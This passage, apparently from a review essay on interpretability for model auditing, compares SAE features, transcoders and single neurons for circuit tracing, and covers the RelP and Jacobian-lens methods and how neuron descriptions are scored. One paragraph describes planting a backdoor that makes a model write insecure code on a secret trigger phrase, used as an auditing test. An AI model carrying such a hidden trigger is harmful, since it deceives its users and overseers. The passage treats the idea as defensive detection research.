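Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models it increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was usually lower and did not increase in this way. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a meaningless feature could also activate on many tokens,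 and the noisy control did have high entropy. But it showed a difference between trained and random models that the description scores did not.

They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. On a real model, an auditor could combine the entropy measure with the retraining check that Gerasimov and colleagues tried on a random GPT-2. The auditor should also be wary of a description that only names a word.

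### Tasks with a known solution

A third kind of test uses a real model on a task that researchers already understand. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers have traced how GPT-2 Small predicts this word. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Chanin, built a supervised dictionary for this task as a standard for judging SAEs. In a later paper by Makelov, cited by Heap and colleagues, SAEs matched supervised features at steering the model on this task.

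Testing against a known circuit in a trained model is closer to an audit than testing on artificial data, because a trained model performs the computation. But the "known" circuit is the result of an interpretability study, so it could be incomplete. A supervised dictionary contains only the properties its makers thought of, so an SAE that divides the same information differently may score lower without being wrong.

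Board games provide a firmer answer, because anyone can work out the position of every piece from the list of moves. Researchers can check whether a feature stands for something like "a knight on f3". Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are naturally sparse, and a random network can preserve that sparsity. I suspect it also matters that a word's identity is given in the input, while a model that reads a list of moves has to compute where the pieces are, which a random network has not learned to do.

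### Artificial data and its assumptions

Artificial activations have the same weakness as SimTB's scans. The experimenter builds them as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is also the structure an SAE assumes in a language model. If the model stores some concepts as curves, or as directions whose meaning changes with their length, no experiment of this kind will reveal it. Success on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary recovers a real model's parts.

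Failure is stronger evidence than success, since a method that cannot recover the kind of parts it assumes gives little reason for confidence on other data. Korznikov and colleagues make this argument, and add that more realistic data would only be harder. I am less sure of that, because in one respect their artificial problem was harder than the real one. By the compressed sensing formula with a constant of 1, 3,200 features with 20 active need about 100 dimensions, which is all the artificial data had. Their Gemma dictionaries, with 73,728 features and 160 active, would need about 980 of the 2,304 dimensions available.

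The results also depend on the training settings and the data. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on the more realistic artificial data that Chanin used, and their BatchTopK SAE with 20 active features reached an average similarity of only 0.32 to the true directions. When Chanin trained SAEs with the settings recommended for that data, none averaged below 0.56, though the two studies calculated the average differently. The correlation between the bias-removal benchmark and true quality also varied, from +0.90 to −0.10, as Chanin changed how often and how strongly the artificial features were active. A test on one artificial dataset is not enough to recommend or reject a method.

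Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that TopK's success does not carry over to real models, because restricted TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But they had argued that those scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, TopK may be better on real activations even if the scores don't show it.

The vectors in all the artificial datasets come from a formula, and no later layer uses them. These tests can therefore show whether a dictionary recovers directions, but finding out whether a model relies on those directions requires experiments on a working network.

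### Recording and changing every unit

Such experiments are far easier on a language model than on a brain. Mikulan and colleagues could stimulate only where surgeons had placed electrodes, but a researcher with access to a model's weights can record every neuron on every token, change any of them, and rerun the same input without the change. The researcher could also add a chosen direction to the residual stream, much like a pulse at a known place, and check whether a dictionary isolates it. As with the pulse, success would show only that the dictionary can detect an artificial signal.

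Controls are also easier to run on models than on brains. Heap and colleagues compared several models with copies in which all the connections were random, which no neuroscientist can do with a person's brain. Descriptions of single neurons need controls as well, such as descriptions of random directions in the same layer.

A researcher can also plant a behaviour, for example by training a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a secret phrase, and then ask an auditor to find the phrase. The researcher knows the trigger and its effect, but not which neurons or directions connect them, because training determined that. The test can therefore show whether a unit led the auditor to the phrase and whether ablating it stops the insecure code, but not whether it is the one correct part.

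## Tracing a computation through neurons and through learned features

An auditor who has found a unit that responds to a secret phrase still has to work out how the phrase leads the model to write insecure code. Circuit tracing is the usual method for this. Researchers choose a number that measures the behaviour, score every unit by its effect on that number, keep the k units with the highest scores and ablate the rest. If the behaviour persists, those k units are a candidate circuit.

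Arora and colleagues judge circuits by their faithfulness and completeness. Let m(U) be the average value of the chosen number when only the units in U work normally and all the others stay at their average activations:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything outside the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

Suppose the logit for the right verb exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 4.0 in the full model and by 0 when every unit is ablated. If the gap is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the other units intact, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2 / 4.0 = 0.05. An ideal circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

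A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If a model has two mechanisms that each produce the behaviour alone, a circuit containing only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness, where lower is better, will also be close to 1. An auditor who ablated that circuit to stop the insecure code would find that the model still wrote it.

### Subjects and verbs

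Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on a standard test of grammar. A model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". The nearest noun is plural in both cases, so the model has to use the earlier one. For each of the test's four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection. The SAEs had eight features for every dimension of the vectors they describe.

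Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues closed most of the gap with two changes. First, they measured neuron activations before the down projection, the matrix that compresses them into the MLP layer's output. Circuits of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the output, whose axes are largely arbitrary. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but the second change, a better way of scoring the units, removed most of the remaining difference.

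### Scoring every neuron at once

The most direct way to score a neuron is to run the model on one sentence, replace the neuron's activation with its value from the paired sentence, and measure how much the logit gap changes. This takes a separate run for each of the model's 458,752 neurons. A faster method calculates the slope of the logit gap with respect to every activation at once, then multiplies each slope by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences. The estimate can be far off when the slope changes between those two values.

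Suppose a neuron's activation v is 3 on the plural sentence and 0 on the singular one, and the neuron adds ReLU(v − 1) to the logit gap. Its true effect is 2. The slope is 1 at v = 3, which gives an estimate of 3, and 0 at v = 0, which gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the slope over the whole path:

score = (difference in activation) × (average slope along the path)

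The slope is 1 at seven of ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3 and 0 at the other three, so the score is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. That is close, but each point needs its own backward pass through the network, and the estimates are noisy in deep models.

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It fixes the parts of the network that make slopes change at the values they had on the sentence being analyzed. For example, SiLU(z) equals z multiplied by 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At z = 2 the second factor is 0.88, so RelP treats the function as 0.88z. It also freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream.

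A gated neuron still multiplies two inputs together, which causes double counting. Take the neuron from the first section, with a gate input of 2, an up value of −1.5 and an activation of about −2.64. With the 0.88 frozen, each input multiplied by its slope gives the same number:

credit to the gate input = 2 × (0.88 × −1.5) = −2.64

credit to the up value = −1.5 × (0.88 × 2) = −2.64

The two credits add up to −5.28, twice the activation. RelP's "half rule" halves each credit so that they add up to the activation itself. Without this rule, a path's score would double at each gated layer, and the score of a path through ten such layers would be 1,024 times too large.

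In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) checked the method against direct replacement on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by direct replacement, compared with 0.006 for the single-slope method. This test did not cover individual neurons or IG. When they compared RelP with IG on SAE features in a small model, the circuits were about equally faithful and RelP took less compute.

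RelP was clearly better than IG on neurons. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped only slightly with SAEs for the MLP output, and not at all with SAEs for the residual stream. The researchers used the frozen model only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuit by ablating units in the original model, so a poor approximation would have led to a poor score.

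### Without matched pairs

An auditor investigating a strange behaviour may not know what to change in a prompt to make it stop. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only one sentence from each pair, scoring each neuron by its activation times its slope, using zero as the alternative activation. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other units when scored with IG, and RelP made the neuron circuits smaller still. They still tested these circuits by comparing the right verb with the wrong one, so an auditor could drop the paired prompts but would still need a number that measures the behaviour.

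The paper also repeats the paired test on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Neuron activations again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs, about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model. These circuits were close in size to those found with SAEs. For the smaller model, an SAE dictionary with 65,000 features did not give noticeably smaller circuits than one with 16,000.

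### From Dallas to Austin

Choosing a verb takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin, and you can't tell from the answer alone which it did.

The researchers scored each neuron by its effect on the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset they tried. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

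They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The model evidently uses a representation of Texas to reach the answer Austin. The grouping is weaker evidence than the steering results, which could have contradicted the labels. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, already knew which groups an earlier study had found, and could choose a different multiplier for each group.

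According to an automatically generated description, one neuron in the "say a capital" group responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied only this neuron's activation, from zero to twice its normal value, on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. In most of them, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

### The cross-layer transcoder's account

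The earlier study, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. It replaced the model's MLP layers with these features, added back the reconstruction errors on the prompt being studied, and froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors. Each feature's input was then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, which the study presented as a graph.

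*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains a step from Dallas to Texas, after which features for "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin". Tracing the computation through neurons in Llama gave essentially the same result. Since the two analyses used different models and different units, the intermediate step is probably not an artefact of either method, but the agreement doesn't show which unit is better.

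Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained separately on each layer. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced that path to features in the first layer.

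This simplification may hide something the model does. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph is unfaithful to the model if the model also works this way. They tested faithfulness more generally by making the same change in the substitute and the real model and comparing the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

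Ameisen and colleagues also compared their features with neurons, and the neurons did much worse. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison kept only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, and never applied gradient-based tracing to the ordinary neurons. The two groups also tested neurons for different purposes. A substitute model has to reproduce the original's behaviour on any text from a few active units, whereas a circuit has to reproduce only one behaviour, and researchers can choose its neurons for that purpose. Neurons that are inadequate for building a substitute model could therefore easily be good enough for tracing a circuit.

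### Are neurons as sparse as SAE features?

Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". The way they handled reconstruction error does not seem to have biased the comparison toward neurons. An SAE's whole error vector could be included in the circuit if its score was high enough, and counting it as one node makes SAE circuits look smaller than they are.

The claim covers more methods than the experiment compared, since the experiment did not include transcoders. When MLP neurons are the units, the circuits also leave out attention. The attention layers keep running throughout, so a circuit of "200 neurons" also relies on whatever attention contributes. The task was also among the simplest language tasks, since the model only had to choose between two forms of a verb in a fixed template.

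Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit had 226 SAE features or 2,242 neurons, and ablating either reduced task performance by a similar amount. Much of this tenfold difference in size comes from how they chose the units. For each example they kept the top 10% of units, then built the task's circuit from units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They took that 10% from all 239,616 neurons but only from the 10,700 to 31,100 features that received a score, so the neuron circuits for single examples were already about 8 to 22 times larger.

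The experiment shows that a couple of hundred features can matter as much to these tasks as a couple of thousand neurons. It leaves open whether a couple of hundred well-chosen neurons would matter as much. The two kinds of circuit also did not cover the same computation, because the features came from the residual stream, which carries the outputs of both the attention and MLP layers.

Li and Subramani also found that both neuron circuits and feature circuits vary from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the units in a task's circuit made up only 9.4% of the average example's circuit for neurons and 17.3% for features. The addition task accounted for most of the difference between these two figures. Ablating a task's neurons still harmed that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, so the recurring neurons are not just noise. But an auditor who traces one suspicious answer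 should not expect to find the same neurons when tracing the next.

The list also depends on how the auditor scores the neurons. Li and Subramani found circuits in five models using both RelP and a version of IG, and on average only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Two auditors could therefore report largely different circuits for the same behaviour, even though they start from the same neurons.

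### A small circuit can be hard to read

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the grammar task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Learned features have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning, and the researchers group the features by hand.

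Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in the circuit. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose effect depended on the last digit of the answer. They found a strong one for each of the ten digits. As a check, they ran the same search for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9. They found one strong neuron for 2 and one for 5, but only because those remainders depend on the last digit. For 3, 7 and 9, which should play no role in decimal addition, no neuron did much better than chance, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to be flukes of searching through so many neurons.

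The neuron for sums ending in 7 separated them from other sums almost perfectly. Its automatic description mentions years ending in 7 in discussions of "US presidents or historical timelines". Despite the shared 7, few auditors would guess from this description that the neuron helps the model add. A plot of the neuron's effect on every sum made its role obvious, which suggests that auditors should look at what neurons do on the task they are auditing as well as at their general descriptions.

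### Neurons inside transcoders

The disagreement over units may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a feature a "neuron feature" if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes closely match those of a single neuron. In all but one of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features made up at least 40% of the circuit graph nodes in the last third of the layers. In early layers, the share never exceeded about a third.

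The other features may be less faithful to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05. Features that copy a neuron's weights were bound to do well on this test, but the low score for the rest suggests that they help match the layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers also resembled neurons less, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

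Neither neurons nor transcoder features were better on every measure. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and corrected the layer's output with a trained matrix, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the layer's output was worse. In circuit graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the output's source unexplained than neurons did, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

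Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at picking out specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best unit of each kind for each of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. An auditor searching for a trigger phrase would have good reason to try a transcoder, particularly in early layers.

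Shabalin and Piotrowski also traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer were active, but each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. These features make the circuit easier to read, but the researchers are uncertain to what extent the model itself represents them.

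## How well single neurons can be described

An auditor who traces a behaviour to a few hundred neurons must still work out what each one does. That is practical only if the auditor can ignore most of the network on any one token, each neuron has few functions, and a short description predicts when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues tested all three conditions on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and concluded that neurons are usable units. The scores are high, but some of the tests are easier than an auditor's work.

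### Neurons needed for one token

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts. In each layer, the experts that its router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in every layer on every token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6% less probability.

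A small average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues also describe "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that the cut had harmed the model's reasoning. Double-negative activations are presumably those where the gate input and the up value are both negative, as in the "again" cases in OLMo-7B. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so such an activation is at most 0.28 times the size of the up value, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will usually discard it.

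The 92.2% also leaves out part of the layer. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under this rule. The figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

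When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% of them were enough to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. That is about one and a half times the original 7.8%, but still a small minority.

Model size makes a bigger difference. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs a little over half as large a share of them. The last column of the table spreads each family's increase in neurons needed evenly over its range of sizes.

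| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.2× |

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, but these counts probably overstate how many an auditor would need to read. The rule ranks neurons by how strongly they fire, but a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on what later layers do with it. Ranking by effect might keep fewer neurons. Setting a neuron to zero can also do more harm than holding it at its average, because later layers may depend on its usual contribution.

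The test is also more demanding than most audits, because it requires preserving the model's whole prediction on every kind of text. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with roughly one hundred neurons, but those neurons had to decide only between two forms of a verb. An auditor with a specific question has a task closer to verb agreement. The counts are discouraging, though, for an auditor who wants to show that nothing harmful happens on a token, since that task is closer to preserving the whole prediction.

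Some evidence suggests that neurons are easier to describe when the influential ones are selected first. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project of about 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B. When the analysis covered only the neurons with the largest causal effects, comparing their activations across prompts often revealed stable roles, such as tracking an entity. These roles were not visible when all the neurons were included. The project was small, and its findings may not extend beyond the settings it tried.

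### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and explains in a long note how much the numbers depend on who is counting.

Weak activations are a large part of what makes single neurons hard to describe. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Whether such a neuron has one function or several depends on how weak an activation the researcher is willing to count. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

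Researchers also use different cutoffs for which activations to read. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron responds strongly to one token in 100,000. A researcher who reads the top 1% of its activations will see 999 other tokens for every mention of the ship and may call the neuron incoherent. Another who reads only activations above half the maximum will see almost only mentions of the ship. But if a neuron has one extremely high activation, the second rule could exclude most of its real responses. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range and is "somewhat against" a standard rule for all of them. That may well be the best way to understand a neuron, but it makes a figure like 90% hard for others to reproduce. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

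Some of the extra functions that neurons appear to have are artifacts of the tools used to describe them. Cammarata found that the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations often occurred just before the word "boat". The tool had not revealed this pattern because it used only the text before each token, while the neuron was helping to predict the text that came after.

Tigges and colleagues tried to make the counting less subjective by grouping a neuron's firings by circuit. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Firings with similar circuits form a mode. For example, a neuron might fire on "Denver" in a text about a city and on "Aspen" in a text about skiing. If the same earlier neurons drive it and the same later neurons use its output both times, both firings belong to one mode despite the different topics. If it also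 fires on weather reports through a separate set of neurons, those firings form a second mode. In one of their real examples, a Colorado neuron has a rare tornado mode.

They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. Neurons with several important modes had only a small number of them. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. These findings are consistent with Cammarata's estimate of 90% but do not confirm it, because "most" could mean far less than 90% and the two counts concern different models and different definitions of a job.

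Grouping circuits into modes requires choosing how similar two circuits must be to share a mode. Neuroscientists had the same problem choosing the number of components in ICA, and a sensible check would be to see whether the result holds over a range of settings. Weighting modes by their causal effect raises another difficulty for audits, because rare modes get little weight. The tornado mode contributes little to the Colorado neuron's average effect for this reason, and a mode that responds to a secret trigger would be even rarer.

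### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap instead studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron always writes along the same vector w, or along −w when its activation is negative. To turn these vectors into words, they used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which a team at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

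An older method, the logit lens, takes a vector from the middle of the model and multiplies it by the last matrix, the one that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones. The J-lens first translates the vector into the coordinates of the final layer:

J = average of (change in the final stream ÷ small change in the stream at this layer)

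scores = W_U × norm(J × h)

J is a matrix of slopes, h is the vector to interpret, norm rescales it, and W_U is the last matrix. The average covers 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one.

Suppose a stream has only two coordinates, and the last matrix maps the first to "car" and the second to "boat". The logit lens would decode the vector (1, 0) as "car". But if the remaining layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 1) on average, the J-lens would score "boat" higher, which better reflects the vector's effect on the model's output.

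A researcher applies the lens to a neuron's w and −w and gets a ranked list of words for each. For the "John" neuron, the list for −w is the one that matters. The neuron activates on unrelated texts about password cracking and the Gospels, but it promotes a single word, "John", that completes both.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An example of two unrelated concepts at once would be a vector that pushes towards both "John" and "banana". A neuron can respond to unrelated triggers, such as the hacker's tool and the evangelist, without having unrelated effects, because it writes the same vector each time and only the vector's sign and strength can change.

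The finding is only as reliable as the lens, and the evidence for the lens is strong on some points. The Anthropic team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When the team swapped the lens's directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

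They then split vectors for whole concepts into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the typical vector's variance, yet swapping it put the new item in the top five 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so only 5% of the time. The lens therefore picks out a small part of the activation that strongly influences what the model can report.

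The remainder still affects the model's output. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage whose next word should be an adjective, the model produced one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when they asked which part of speech would come next. A neuron whose effect on grammar doesn't show up in the lens might therefore have an unhelpful list of words, or a list that shows only one of its effects, so that a neuron with two unrelated effects would seem to have just one.

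Averaging also hides some of a neuron's effects. If a neuron's output raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average slope is zero, so the lens will not show the word even though the neuron affects it every time. Concepts that need several tokens are hard to read because each basic lens direction corresponds to one token. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words the lens shows are mostly noise.

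Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also calculates the slopes using relevance propagation, the approach behind RelP. The lens still has one matrix per layer, and it shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

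Hewitt described a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. The J-lens would give the same reading at all four strengths, because it rescales its input and so ranks words the same way whatever the vector's length. A better average would not fix this. Ordinary neurons may not behave like Hewitt's vector, but their strength varies from token to token, so it would be worth checking a neuron's reading by setting its activation to several strengths and watching the output.

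### From a description to a prediction

The usual way to describe a neuron is to show a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced in November that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, they would cover only about 15% of the neurons. The quality of the existing descriptions is a larger uncertainty than their coverage.

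Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron before describing it. They then gave the description to a separate model, the judge, and tested what the judge could predict from it. In the simplest test, the judge was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that make the neuron fire from random text.

That would be an impressive score on an exam, but neurons with narrow meanings are silent on almost all text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge misses 5% of real firings and wrongly predicts a firing in 5% of the other passages. In a million passages, the neuron fires in 1,000 and the judge catches 950 of them. It also raises 49,950 false alarms. Only 950 of its 50,900 predicted firings are real, or about 2%. The share depends heavily on how often the neuron fires:

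| Passages in which the neuron fires | Predicted firings that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

An auditor can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of error the judge makes. If half of the test passages make the neuron fire, a judge that misses 10% of the firings and never raises a false alarm also scores 95%, and every firing it predicts is real. A judge that catches every firing but raises false alarms on 10% of the other passages scores 95% too, but for the neuron in the example, only about 1% of the firings it predicts would be real. An auditor should ask for the two error rates separately.

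Random text also makes the test easy for descriptions that are too broad. For example, a neuron that fires only on Colorado might be described as firing on "US states". If 5% of random passages mention a state, the judge will catch every real firing, raise false alarms on 5% of the rest, and score 97.5%, even though the neuron doesn't fire on the other 49 states. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake. Such near misses are a much better test than random text, particularly for an auditor who needs to know whether a neuron responds to deception or just to arguments.

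An auditor can run the model to see exactly when a neuron fires, so descriptions are more useful for choosing which neurons to look at. But the rarity of relevant neurons causes problems here too. Suppose that 20 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B matter to a hidden behaviour, and the auditor searches the descriptions for them. If the search wrongly selects just 1% of the other neurons, the auditor will have almost 4,600 false leads. Tracing the behaviour first and reading descriptions afterwards avoids most of these, provided the auditor already has a behaviour to trace.

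The second test asks more of the description. The judge reads a passage and estimates the neuron's activation at each token, with only the description to go on. The researchers run the model with these simulated activations in place of the real ones and measure how much of the harm from ablating the neuron they repair:

score = (loss when ablated − loss when simulated) / (loss when ablated − best achievable loss)

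If the loss is 2.10 with the neuron ablated, 2.04 with simulated activations, and 2.02 with the best possible simulation, the score is 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%. The denominator is the increase in loss that a simulation could undo, which may be less than the full increase caused by ablation. In this example, if the intact model has a loss of 2.00, the simulation undoes only 60% of the full increase. Tigges and colleagues report a score of 73%.

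I find this test more persuasive than the detection score, because a broad description would make the simulated neuron fire in the wrong places, and the test penalises mistakes according to how much they affect the model. However, it covers only stretches where the neuron is strongly active, and a score for individual neurons doesn't show what would happen if simulations replaced hundreds of neurons at once.

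In a third test, Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely summarised the corpus would be unlikely to achieve this. The test shows that a description identifies one effective trigger, but the neuron may have others. For the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, the synthesised images that activated it most strongly helped mislead the people who described it. An agent that sees the activation after every attempt might also succeed by trial and error. Giving the agent another neuron's description would show how much the right description contributes.

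### Whether random directions would do as well

All of these scores need to be compared with scores for other directions in the space of neuron activations, because a capable agent might find any direction sparse and describable. If so, the scores would reflect the agent's ability more than the properties of neurons.

Researchers argued over whether single neurons are especially meaningful in image networks long before they did in language models. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of neurons seemed as meaningful as single neurons, judging by the images that activated each most strongly. Four years later, David Bau and colleagues compared neurons with a fixed list of visual concepts, then rotated the axes of the activation space and repeated the comparison. Fewer of the rotated directions matched a concept, which suggested that single neurons were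 more meaningful than arbitrary combinations.

Part of the disagreement may come from looking only at the strongest activations. In a random direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons, a typical neuron has a weight of about 1/64, and some have weights three times as large. If one of those fires at 100 times the usual spread of activations, it contributes 100 × 3/64, or about 4.7 times the usual spread of the whole sum. The direction's top examples will therefore mostly be the top examples of a few neurons. They could look quite meaningful because those neurons are meaningful, even though the direction was chosen at random.

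Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline in their analysis of circuit roles. This control is better suited to that analysis than to a collection of top examples. A random direction combines many neurons that respond to different inputs, so if neurons are real units of the computation, a random direction should have more modes than a neuron, and those modes should be harder to tell apart. The 95% and 73% scores, however, cover only neurons. To measure how much of that success is due to the neuron axes, the same agents would need to describe random directions and the same judge would need to score the descriptions.

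Other evidence already suggests that the neuron axes are special to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues found a small share of universal neurons in GPT-2, and Linsefors's argument about interference gives a theoretical reason to expect the axes to be special. Arora and colleagues compared neuron activations with the coordinates of the MLP output, but this addresses a slightly different question because those coordinates are not random directions among the neurons.

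### Weak activations and unusual text

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Strong firings affect the model's output more than weak ones, and descriptions fit them better. Neurons can look messy when they are barely active, but an auditor can usually ignore this if it hardly affects the output.

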